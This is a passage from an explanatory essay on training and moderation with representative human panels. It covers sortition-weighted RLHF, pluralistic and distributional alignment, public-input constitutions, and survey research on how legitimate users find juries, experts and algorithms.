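Suppose group X supplies 80% of the raters and prefers A 70% of the time. Group Y supplies the other 20% and prefers A 20% of the time.

| Weight of X and Y | Support for A | Reward gap | Higher-scoring answer |
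|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% | +0.41 | A |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% | −0.20 | B |

The model now learns to prefer the other answer, even though nobody has changed their mind. This happens once Y has more than 40% of the weight. If Y makes up half of the chatbot's users, equal weights only correct for recruiting too few people from Y. But if Y makes up a fifth of users, equal weights give the group more influence than its share, which needs the same kind of justification as extra seats on a jury.

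Training can also turn a modest majority into a near-certain answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the chatbot directly on preference labels, without a reward model. A number in its loss, β, controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B, and training fits the labels perfectly, the odds of A become (s / (1 − s)) to the power of 1/β, where s is the share of labels that favour A. With β at 0.1, 60% support gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model chooses A over B 98% of the time. With 45% support, it chooses A only 12% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of a perfect fit, but it pushes in this direction, so choosing different raters can change the model's answers much more than it changes the level of support.

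### A panel drawn by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this with real preference labels in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on such labels.) They chose raters by sortition, the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use.

Their data came from PRISM, one of the few public datasets that link preferences to detailed information about the people who gave them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the UK and US censuses. The crowdworkers talked to chatbots and rated the answers without guidelines on what counts as a good one. Sana and colleagues turned every pair of answers with different scores into a comparison, producing 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters.

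They then selected the raters as follows:

1. **Set quotas.** The panel had to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with each category's share within 10% of its target. (For a 50% target, that means 45% to 55%.) The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.
2. **Build a lottery.** An algorithm called LEXIMIN chose a probability for every panel that met the quotas. It made the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the second least likely rater's, and so on. Two people with the same recorded traits got the same chance.
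3. **Train a "hard panel" model.** The researchers drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs.
4. **Train a "soft panel" model.** They kept everyone's pairs but weighted each rater by their chance of selection, πᵢ.

If Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's comparisons and the panel has k members, the two objectives are

hard loss = (1/k) Σ Lᵢ, summed over the panel's members, and

soft loss = (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ, summed over all raters.

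Averaging each person's comparisons first stops someone who rated a lot of answers from counting for more than someone who rated a few.

The soft loss is the average of the hard loss over all the panels that the lottery could draw. For example, a panel might have two seats to fill from three raters, with a quota that requires someone over 60. If only one rater is over 60, that person always serves, and the other two each serve half the time. Over many draws, the three raters supply 50%, 25% and 25% of the training signal, which are their soft weights.

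Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They started from versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, because that training would have mixed in other people's preferences. For comparison, they also trained on all of PRISM without weighting the data, and on its ready-made US sample.

The test used 75 principles from Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, who had asked about 1,000 US adults how an AI should behave. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, all five models answered them, and GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times in different orders. The score below is the average number of other models that a model beat, out of four. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version:

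| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The smaller models finished in the same order. In head-to-head comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0%. The soft panel's advantage roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models, from 0.038 to 0.076 points.

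Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative panel makes a model's behaviour better reflect the public's values. The large gap in scores between the hard and soft panels is a problem for this explanation. Both are meant to have the same mix of people, so if the mix were what mattered, they should have scored about the same.

Dataset size could also explain the results, because the models trained on fewer pairs did better. Every model got the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's model saw each pair about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. Sana and colleagues found that the small datasets had changed the models more. When they retrained those models with fewer updates to match the size of the changes, the models ranked in the same order. But the hard panel's model still saw each pair about 12 times. The main comparison doesn't include the obvious control,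 a random panel of 145 people with no quotas.

The soft panel uses the same pairs as the unweighted model, so its 52% win rate is probably a better estimate of what reweighting achieves. However, the two models differ in more than the demographic weights, because the soft panel also averages each rater's comparisons first. In PRISM, only one person rated each prompt, so giving a rater more weight also gives more weight to the topics that person talked about.

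The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. A married, Protestant, college-educated woman in Manchester could fill an American quota. Each quota covered only one trait, so a panel could have the right numbers of women and Black people but too few Black women.

Finally, no person judged the answers. GPT-5.2's five rankings agreed well with each other, but comparing them can't reveal a bias the model shows every time. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons, a small effect but larger than the soft panel's advantage. The result would be much more convincing if real Americans ranked a few hundred of the answers.

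### Which training choices matter most

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both the raters and several technical choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypes and helpfulness. The responses all concerned gender-related topics and came from a model without safety filters. Raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

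Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. (These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.)

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on different groups' ratings and used GPT-4o mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses more favourably,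 so training on their ratings probably changed the models less. The lower scores don't mean that these participants care less about emotional awareness.

The method for handling disagreement made a bigger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
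| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. It also gave the model about three times as many examples, because each response had 3.1 raters on average. But averaging leaves only one rating per response and worked almost as well, so the extra examples can't be the main reason for the larger reduction. If three people rate a response's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2, which still reflects the 5.

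The full-consensus result shows the risk of training only on "clean" labels. Disagreement is so common that discarding the disputed responses removes most of the data, and the model can learn little from what remains.

A five-point scale also reduced toxicity more than a yes-or-no scale, by 0.242 compared with 0.198. The trade-off appeared when Ali and colleagues trained a model both to reduce toxicity and to increase emotional awareness. Toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they trained only to reduce toxicity. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084, only slightly more than the 0.068 gained from toxicity training alone.

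Adding a goal reduced safety somewhat, but the study detected no downside to including more people's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. That may be too general, since they measured safety mainly as lower toxicity. Someone who thinks chatbots already refuse too much might see the same change as a loss.

### Separate reward models

Reweighting sets the balance between groups before training, so a developer who later wants a different balance has to retrain the model. Separate reward models avoid this by keeping each group's preferences apart until the system chooses an answer. Jury learning similarly lets a developer change the jury's composition without retraining.

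In the example above, X's reward model would put A ahead of B by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and Y's would put B ahead by 1.39. Centre each group's two scores on zero, and add a compromise answer C that neither group minds:

| Answer | X's score | Y's score | Average, 80% X and 20% Y | Average, equal weights | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.42 | −0.69 | **+0.20** | −0.13 | −0.69 |
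| B | −0.42 | +0.69 | −0.20 | **+0.13** | −0.42 |
| C | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.05 | **0.00** |

With the same reward models, weighting the groups by size selects A, weighting them equally selects B, and protecting the less satisfied group selects C.

Adding 10 to all of Y's scores wouldn't change which answers Y prefers, but it would make Y look highly satisfied with every answer, and a rule that protects the less satisfied group would then consider only X's scores. Preference labels don't show how the two groups' zero points compare, so the developer has to set them.

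*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on this and related methods. Some systems train a reward model for each known group, while others look for clusters in the preferences. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a cluster can predict choices well without corresponding to any real community or stable set of values. They also note that equal weighting depends on how the developer draws the groups, because splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence, just as splitting a demographic group can give it more jury seats.

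No combining rule can represent a group that supplied no data. Training a separate reward model for each group also leaves fewer labels per model, so the smallest groups are likely to get the least reliable ones.

### Matching the spread of views

Someone who asks how Americans feel about education spending wants to know how opinion divides, so the majority's answer alone isn't enough. *Distributional alignment* means training a model to give each answer as often as people do.

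If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, the training minimises

loss = −Σ P(y) log Q(y),

which is lowest when Q equals P. Simulated assemblies have used the same loss with votes invented by a language model. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used real survey answers instead. The main dataset has 1,506 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. On one of them, 53.8% of people called education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% gave it a lower priority and 3.9% opposed it.

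Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of the questions and tested it on others. Jo compared the model's answers with the public's using Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's spread into the public's. Training reduced the average distance on the test questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Making the original model spread its answers more evenly, with the same setting for every question, reduced it only to 0.17. The trained model must therefore have learned something about where opinions differ, and not just to sound less certain.

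Training on one topic nearly always helped with others. Training on questions about politics and COVID, for example, improved the model's predictions about trust in institutions. A developer may therefore not need a panel's views on every subject, although these were all American survey questions and some of the topics overlapped.

Open questions were harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." About 30% of the time, the original model gave none of the human respondents' answers. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions, and the average mismatch fell by only 7 percentage points.

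The training also had side effects. Training on political opinions lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* answers raised it. The *Family Feud* model could no longer tell a joke. It would write "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" and then stop. It also cut off about a third of its stories early. Jo thinks it had learned to keep everything short. A 1-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might be less affected, but developers should test for damage well outside the subject of the training.

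A model can also match the population as a whole while being badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

More basically, matching the spread leaves contested decisions to chance. If 60% of people would remove a comment, a model that matches them will remove it 60% of the time, so two users who post the same comment could get opposite verdicts. The method suits questions about what people think, but a platform that has to act still needs a voting rule.

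### Preferences that the answers leave out

All of these methods depend on the panel having something to disagree about. Raters usually choose between answers that language models wrote. If those answers all reflect similar values, even a perfectly representative panel can't show that it would have preferred different ones.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this is. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers were written to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise security or self-expression. For instance, a bereaved user might want comfort that draws on faith or a reply that leaves religion out.

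People's choices varied widely in every country. Nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, the set included one with traditional values 15% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", rather than generating each separately. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Asking one model this way worked better than collecting separate answers from all 21 models.

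They also tested whether models could learn from the results. Using PRISM's prompts, they had an AI judge pick the answers closest to a chosen value, then trained models on those picks. Models trained on picks from PRISM's original answers barely changed from their default behaviour, while those trained on picks from the more varied answers expressed the chosen value better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge picked the answers and scored the models, so these percentages don't measure how people would rate the models. The comparison between the two sets of answers is still fair because both used the same judge.

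This is a problem for the sortition experiment, which relied on PRISM's original answers. Its panel could change which of those answers the model preferred, but it couldn't ask for one that was missing.

Meta released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, that uses the more varied answers:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
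| Comparisons by a typical annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None | 2,582 |
| Written reasons | For whole conversations | For 44% of individual comparisons |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US and UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |

The prompts with ten or more annotators are especially useful for building juries because they show how different people judge the same answers, which PRISM can't show directly. For image generators, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) offers similar feedback on 1,000 prompts, from raters with many combinations of demographic traits.

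### Turning reasons into principles

Preference labels leave out people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One chatbot answer is a request to rephrase in English, and a longer one is a polite question about what the two words mean. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A program given only this choice might infer that people like detail, but the annotator's written reason was that the short answer seemed "a little snarky".

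Written principles can preserve such reasons. The Constitutional AI method trains a model on a list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its own answers to fit the principles, and an AI judge then chooses between answers using the same principles. The panel supplies the principles, so it doesn't have to judge thousands of examples.

The best-known public version is Collective Constitutional AI, a project that involved the AI company Anthropic. Its participants broadly matched US adults in age, gender, income and geography. They proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, roughly 38 per participant. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers used the votes to select statements, then grouped and rewrote the statements by hand and fine-tuned a model on the result.

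*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles did as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own. The paper also warns that training on the public's principles is still majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Someone in the minority can at least read a published principle and argue with it, which is much harder to do with a weight inside a reward model.

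Bell and colleagues developed a way to do this with far more people's comments, using language models for most of the work:

1. A language model rewrites each person's comments as general principles. The comments include annotators' reasons for choosing particular answers and PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave.
2. Software groups similar principles. For the PRISM statements, it uses a method designed to keep smaller groups' values represented.
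3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The software scores the summaries and keeps the best. Principles drawn from annotators' reasons score well if they predict which answers people chose, and principles drawn from general statements score well if the statements behind them closely agree.

The researchers took five principles from each source and compared the list with one inferred from preference labels alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the US. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, their ratings showed no significant difference between the lists on most measures, and the labels-only list scored slightly higher on fairness.

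Bell and colleagues take this to mean that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. People who see a whole list notice what it leaves out, such as any rule against false information. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show how much the written reasons helped, because the new list also had an extra source. Compared with annotators explaining their choices, PRISM participants mentioned safety about four times as often and fairness about 16 times as often. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list. General statements about AI may therefore explain most of the preference for the new list.

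Models trained on the two lists also behaved differently. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, 11% of responses from the model trained on the new list contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% from the other model. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

Principles don't resolve the original disagreement. Two people can both vote for "AI should be respectful" and then disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful. Similarly, the guidelines from Judgment Sieve's discussion groups left raters to decide what was condescending. With a constitution, the language model applies the principles to each case, and the panel may never see how it does so.

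Bell and colleagues recommend that developers ask the people concerned to discuss and approve the principles before using them to train a model. Nobody who contributed to the original data saw the final wording, so a high score from the software doesn't mean that those people approved it.

### Public input at OpenAI

OpenAI has used panel judgements to revise the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a later exercise that led the company to change the Spec. Mitchell Gordon, the lead author of "Jury Learning", was one of the four core contributors to *Collective alignment*.

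About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

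The 80% figure is a rough guide to public support for the document. The reasoning model had already learned from human preference data, so its agreement with people may be partly due to that training rather than to the Spec. Participants also judged each prompt separately, without considering what would happen if the model followed the same rule for millions of users.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read comments from a million people.

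OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check the final proposals with participants. The panel was an adviser rather than a jury, because the company was free to ignore it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) would still consider this the safer role, since they argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that collective views inferred by software should guide public debate but not bind anyone.

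The link between panel judgements and released models is indirect. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Model Spec a shared framework for training and evaluation, so a change that began with the panel could affect a released model. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained a released model on the participants' rankings, and Meta presents Community Alignment as a research resource rather than as training data for a particular product. It is unclear whether any laboratory has trained a released chatbot directly on a representative panel's judgements.

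## Whether people accept a jury's decisions

Users may reject a jury's verdict even if the platform chose the jury carefully and predicted its votes accurately. A body has normative legitimacy if it meets some standard that justifies its power, such as representing the people it governs. This differs from perceived legitimacy, which means that those people accept its power, whatever their reasons.

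Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy. If most users accepted a jury that excluded Muslims, the jury would score well in a survey, but Muslims would still have good reason to object to it.

Platforms care about acceptance because they regularly make decisions that some people hate. Pan and colleagues give the example of *Bush v. Gore*, in which the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election. People complied quickly, and the court's standing didn't measurably suffer. The court had what political scientists call "diffuse support", the goodwill that lets people tolerate a decision they dislike. "Specific support" is approval of one particular decision.

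Pan and colleagues adapted most of their survey from the political scientist James Gibson's work on courts. It asks people how far they agree with five statements about a body:

- They are satisfied with how it handled this decision.
- It can be trusted.
- It can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it.
- It should be the authority that makes these decisions.

Each answer runs from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 5 to 25.

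### The same posts, four different deciders

Pan and colleagues wanted to know how much the score depends on who decides. Real experts and jurors would reach different verdicts, making it hard to separate the effect of who decided from the effect of what they decided, so the researchers invented the decisions. They collected 58 Facebook posts, asked 56 people which ones Facebook should remove, and kept nine that had divided opinion (one was included by mistake). Three posts involved hate speech, three incitement to violence and three misinformation.

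The main survey had 93 usable responses from US Facebook users. Each participant saw four posts and said whether each should be removed, then learned what had supposedly happened to it. A program picked each outcome at random and attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury. Participants learned only at the end that none of the decisions were real.

The jury and the expert panel sounded very similar, since both had six members who talked by video and reached a unanimous decision. The jurors were randomly chosen Facebook users trained in the site's rules, while the experts specialised in content moderation, human rights and digital rights.

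The experts scored 1.68 points above the jury and 1.81 above the algorithm, although Pan and colleagues had predicted that the jury would score higher than the experts. The jury's score did not differ significantly from the algorithm's or the contractor's.

The experts also scored 1.02 points above the contractor, but the difference was not significant (standard error 0.60). Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, nevertheless tells policymakers that people see experts as more legitimate than contractors. The main scores don't establish this, but it may well be true. When participants named the process they trusted most, 41% chose experts and 14% chose contractors.

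When participants explained what they disliked about juries, about 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the vetting wasn't strict enough. One complained that jurors "are randomly chosen and could be just about anybody". These participants saw random selection, which is supposed to make a jury fair, as a lack of quality control.

Participants didn't object to group decisions as such, and 42% said in some form that groups can be more trustworthy or impartial than one person. They also recognised that juries are independent of the platform, and 25% expected contractors to carry out the platform's agenda, compared with 2% for juries. But they rarely gave independence as a reason to prefer a jury. Impartiality didn't guarantee trust, since 51% called the algorithm the most impartial process and 34% called it the least trustworthy.

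### Getting the outcome you wanted

Outcome alignment, or how well the decision matched what the participant wanted, had a much larger effect than who made the decision. Pan and colleagues measured it on a five-point scale. Each step up the scale added about 1.9 points to the score, which was more than the experts' lead over the jury. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top added about 7.4 points.

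Experts scored higher overall, but disagreeing with a decision lowered scores by about the same amount for every process. The survey had only 93 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between processes.

Part of the alignment effect is built into the measure, because one of the five statements is about satisfaction with the decision itself. Pan and colleagues also modelled each statement separately, which makes it possible to check how much this matters:

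| Statement about | Effect of one step of alignment | Experts' lead over the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with this decision | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Fairness and impartiality | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Whether Facebook should keep using it | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Whether it should be the authority | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Without the satisfaction statement, the full effect of alignment is about 4.9 points out of a possible 16, still almost three times the experts' lead on the same four statements. Who made a particular decision had almost no effect on how satisfied people were with it, but it mattered more when they considered who should have the power to decide.

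This is awkward for a jury that gives extra seats to a minority. Suppose 60% of users strongly want a comment removed and 40% strongly want it kept. By Pan and colleagues' estimate, siding with the 40% would lower the average legitimacy score by about 1.5 points (7.4 × 0.2), nearly as much as replacing experts with a jury would. A platform that cared only about its average score would always side with the majority. Pan and colleagues reject that conclusion, arguing that diverse perspectives matter even more when users are divided. Their argument is about what a platform ought to do, so the survey can't show whether it is right.

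Alignment also mattered most in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, a survey experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The experiment compared algorithms, human moderators, government agencies and civil society organisations, but not juries. The choice among these four made little difference in either country.

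Being able to contest a decision did not reliably help either. Algorithmic decisions that users could contest got the highest ratings when users agreed with them, but the ratings dropped significantly when users disagreed. This seems at odds with research on courts, cited by Pan and colleagues, in which people felt more fairly treated if they could give their side, whatever the outcome. Reading that an appeal is possible may not make people feel as fairly treated as making one.

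### What a lay jury needs

Because agreement has such a large effect, Martel and colleagues asked only about decisions that people disagree with. They told 3,000 Americans to imagine that a body had ruled against their view on whether a post was "harmfully misleading". Disagreement is the harder test for any institution, since people seldom question its right to decide when they like the result.

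Each respondent rated 20 versions of nine possible deciders, using nearly the same five statements with answers from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for the basic versions, in which the panels had three members who didn't talk to each other and the lay jurors needed no qualifications:

| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
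| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

People rate the basic juries poorly, as they did in Pan and colleagues' survey, and rate a jury of the platform's own users lowest. But Martel and colleagues varied the design of the lay juries. Some had 30 or 3,000 members, some required jurors to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and some let jurors discuss the content.

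The gains from these changes were largely additive. With 30 members, a test and discussion, the nationally representative jury was rated 4.21 and the politically balanced one 4.15, about the same as subject experts who worked separately. Experts who talked to each other were still rated higher, at about 4.33. When respondents chose between two bodies, however, they picked the improved lay juries 67% to 68% of the time and the experts with discussion 66% of the time, effectively a tie.

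Increasing the jury from 30 members to 3,000 brought no further benefit. Discussion helped most panels, but the estimates imply that it did not help a politically balanced jury of three whose members took no test, perhaps because people imagined political opponents quarrelling.

The earlier survey therefore looks like weaker evidence against juries in general. Pan and colleagues' jury had training and discussion, so those features weren't enough to match the experts. But it had only six members and no screening test. Larger juries and screening both raised ratings in the later survey, and screening addresses the complaint that a juror could be "just about anybody". Small size and lack of screening are a plausible explanation for the earlier result, but it is unproven because nobody has tried adding screening to Pan and colleagues' jury.

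The features that win approval can also conflict. If some groups pass the test less often, a jury drawn at random from those who pass will no longer represent the country. A platform could fix this with quotas, but it would need enough qualified people in every group. Discussion among thirty jurors is also expensive. At the roughly $2 per person that Chen and Zhang paid for each discussion, every post would cost about $60.

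Popular features don't necessarily improve decisions either. Respondents liked discussion, but it can strengthen a group's initial majority, and Martel and colleagues note mixed evidence on whether it makes groups more accurate.

### Republicans, Democrats and experts

Republicans and Democrats rated lay juries about equally, but Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did. Republicans rated the best lay juries above even experts who discussed the content, while Democrats preferred the experts. Independents rated the two about the same, at 4.01 and 3.98.

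A lay jury could therefore be the better choice for a platform that mainly wants to avoid appearing to take sides. But its advantage comes from its design, since even Republicans rated subject experts and fact-checkers highest among the basic versions.

Martel and colleagues use this result to question Meta's decision in January 2025 to stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. They doubt that even Meta's right-leaning users want this. The survey dates from the summer of 2023, so opinions may have changed since. Ratings of algorithms are especially likely to be out of date, because most people then had little experience with capable chatbots.

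The question about misleading posts may also have favoured experts, because it is much easier to name an expert on a vaccine claim than on how rude a joke is allowed to be. Experts also led in Pan and colleagues' survey, which included hate speech, so the preference isn't limited to factual disputes, but the survey's nine posts are too few to compare the categories reliably.

A platform could also combine experts and juries. Pan and colleagues suggest that an independent expert panel could write the guidelines and hear appeals in the most controversial cases, or that an expert could help a jury with its discussion. Neither survey tested a combination.

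### Serving on a jury and hearing about one

Fan and Zhang's participants, who had just served as jurors, rated juries as more legitimate than a platform's own decision-making. Pan and colleagues' participants, who had only read a short description, did not rate juries detectably higher than contractors or algorithms. The simplest explanation for the difference is that serving on a jury makes people see juries as more legitimate.

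Serving on a jury gives people a say, and it also makes them more likely to get the outcome they want. When a majority decides, most jurors have voted for the result, and those who changed their minds during the discussion may agree with it too. Some of the jurors' approval could therefore come from agreeing with the outcome rather than from having a say. Fan and Zhang's comparison can't separate the two, because participants had no say in the platform's decisions.

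The Reddit experiment by Micek and Solovey fits this explanation, since the jurors approved of the process but readers saw little difference between the feeds. Jurors are a tiny share of users, and a platform can't count on their enthusiasm spreading to the rest.

It would be fairer to compare how three groups view the same real verdict: the jurors, the person whose post they judged, and users who only heard about it. The views of the person who lost would be the most informative. Pan and colleagues chose to survey bystanders, reasoning that an institution depends on the wider public's support and that most users are never involved in a moderation dispute.

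### Acceptance of predicted juries

None of this shows whether people would accept a jury whose members never see the case. Gordon and colleagues surveyed moderators and ordinary users about the legitimacy of jury learning compared with a standard algorithm, but they put the results in a supplement and don't use them in the paper's argument. Even a favourable result would be hard to interpret, because participants had some say in the process, having designed a jury of their own in the survey, and because they compared jury learning with a standard classifier rather than a panel of experts.

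A predicted jury has features of both a lay jury and an algorithm. In Martel and colleagues' survey, respondents rated the basic algorithm 2.97 and the best lay jury 4.21. A predicted jury could plausibly fall anywhere between the two. A predicted jury can easily have 30 members, and a platform can choose annotators who represent the country and have passed a test. However, its members can't discuss their decisions, and people also value discussion.

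Users may not accept a predicted vote as a real person's vote. In Pan and colleagues' survey, half of the participants who trusted the algorithm least said it lacked human understanding. Attaching jurors' names and backgrounds to the predictions wouldn't answer that objection. Participants with the most trust in the algorithm often set conditions, such as that it be built fairly, that its decisions be checked or that people be able to appeal to a human.

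Jurors might also discover that the model predicts their votes incorrectly. Gordon and colleagues warn that this could reduce public confidence, since people can compare a prediction with what they think. A low average error may not reassure a juror who finds that the model predicted a vote they would never have cast.

Martel and colleagues suggest a more modest role, in which experts or well-qualified lay panels set the standards used to train and test an algorithm. They hope this would give the software some of the panel's legitimacy. The idea is reasonable, but their survey didn't test it.

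Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning on procedural grounds. They don't guarantee fair outcomes, but argue that a classifier is better when someone has openly chosen whose judgements it follows. This is an argument for normative legitimacy, and it could be right even if users didn't care about the procedure. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that many users would look first at whether their side had won.

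### Hiding behind the jury

If people accept a jury's decisions, a company has a reason to misuse the jury. Respondents in Martel and colleagues' survey rated the head of a social media company no higher than a coin flip. A chief executive therefore has a lot to gain from attributing an unpopular decision to a jury, even if the company wrote the rules, picked the jurors and chose the case.

Gordon and colleagues call this risk the "abdication of responsibility". A platform could avoid taking a position on what it allows, then blame the jury when people complain. They trace the risk to choices their method leaves open. Someone has to operate the tool, decide which comments go to a jury and when a new jury is needed, and settle what happens when the jury disagrees with a moderator or another algorithm. None of these decisions appear in the verdict, just as Weibo's verdicts didn't show which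 reports its staff had kept from the jury.

Gordon and colleagues say that the organisation deploying a classifier stays accountable for its decisions. This is surely right in principle, but they don't say who should enforce it. Users would at least need to know which decisions the jury made, which the company made, and how often the company overruled the jury.

Independent people can sometimes push responsibility back to the company. In 2021, Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's account but found that Facebook had failed to impose a proper penalty. Real jurors could also refuse a case or complain publicly about the rules. A model that predicts jurors' ratings can only return a rating, and the people whose ratings it predicts may never learn that the company used the prediction.
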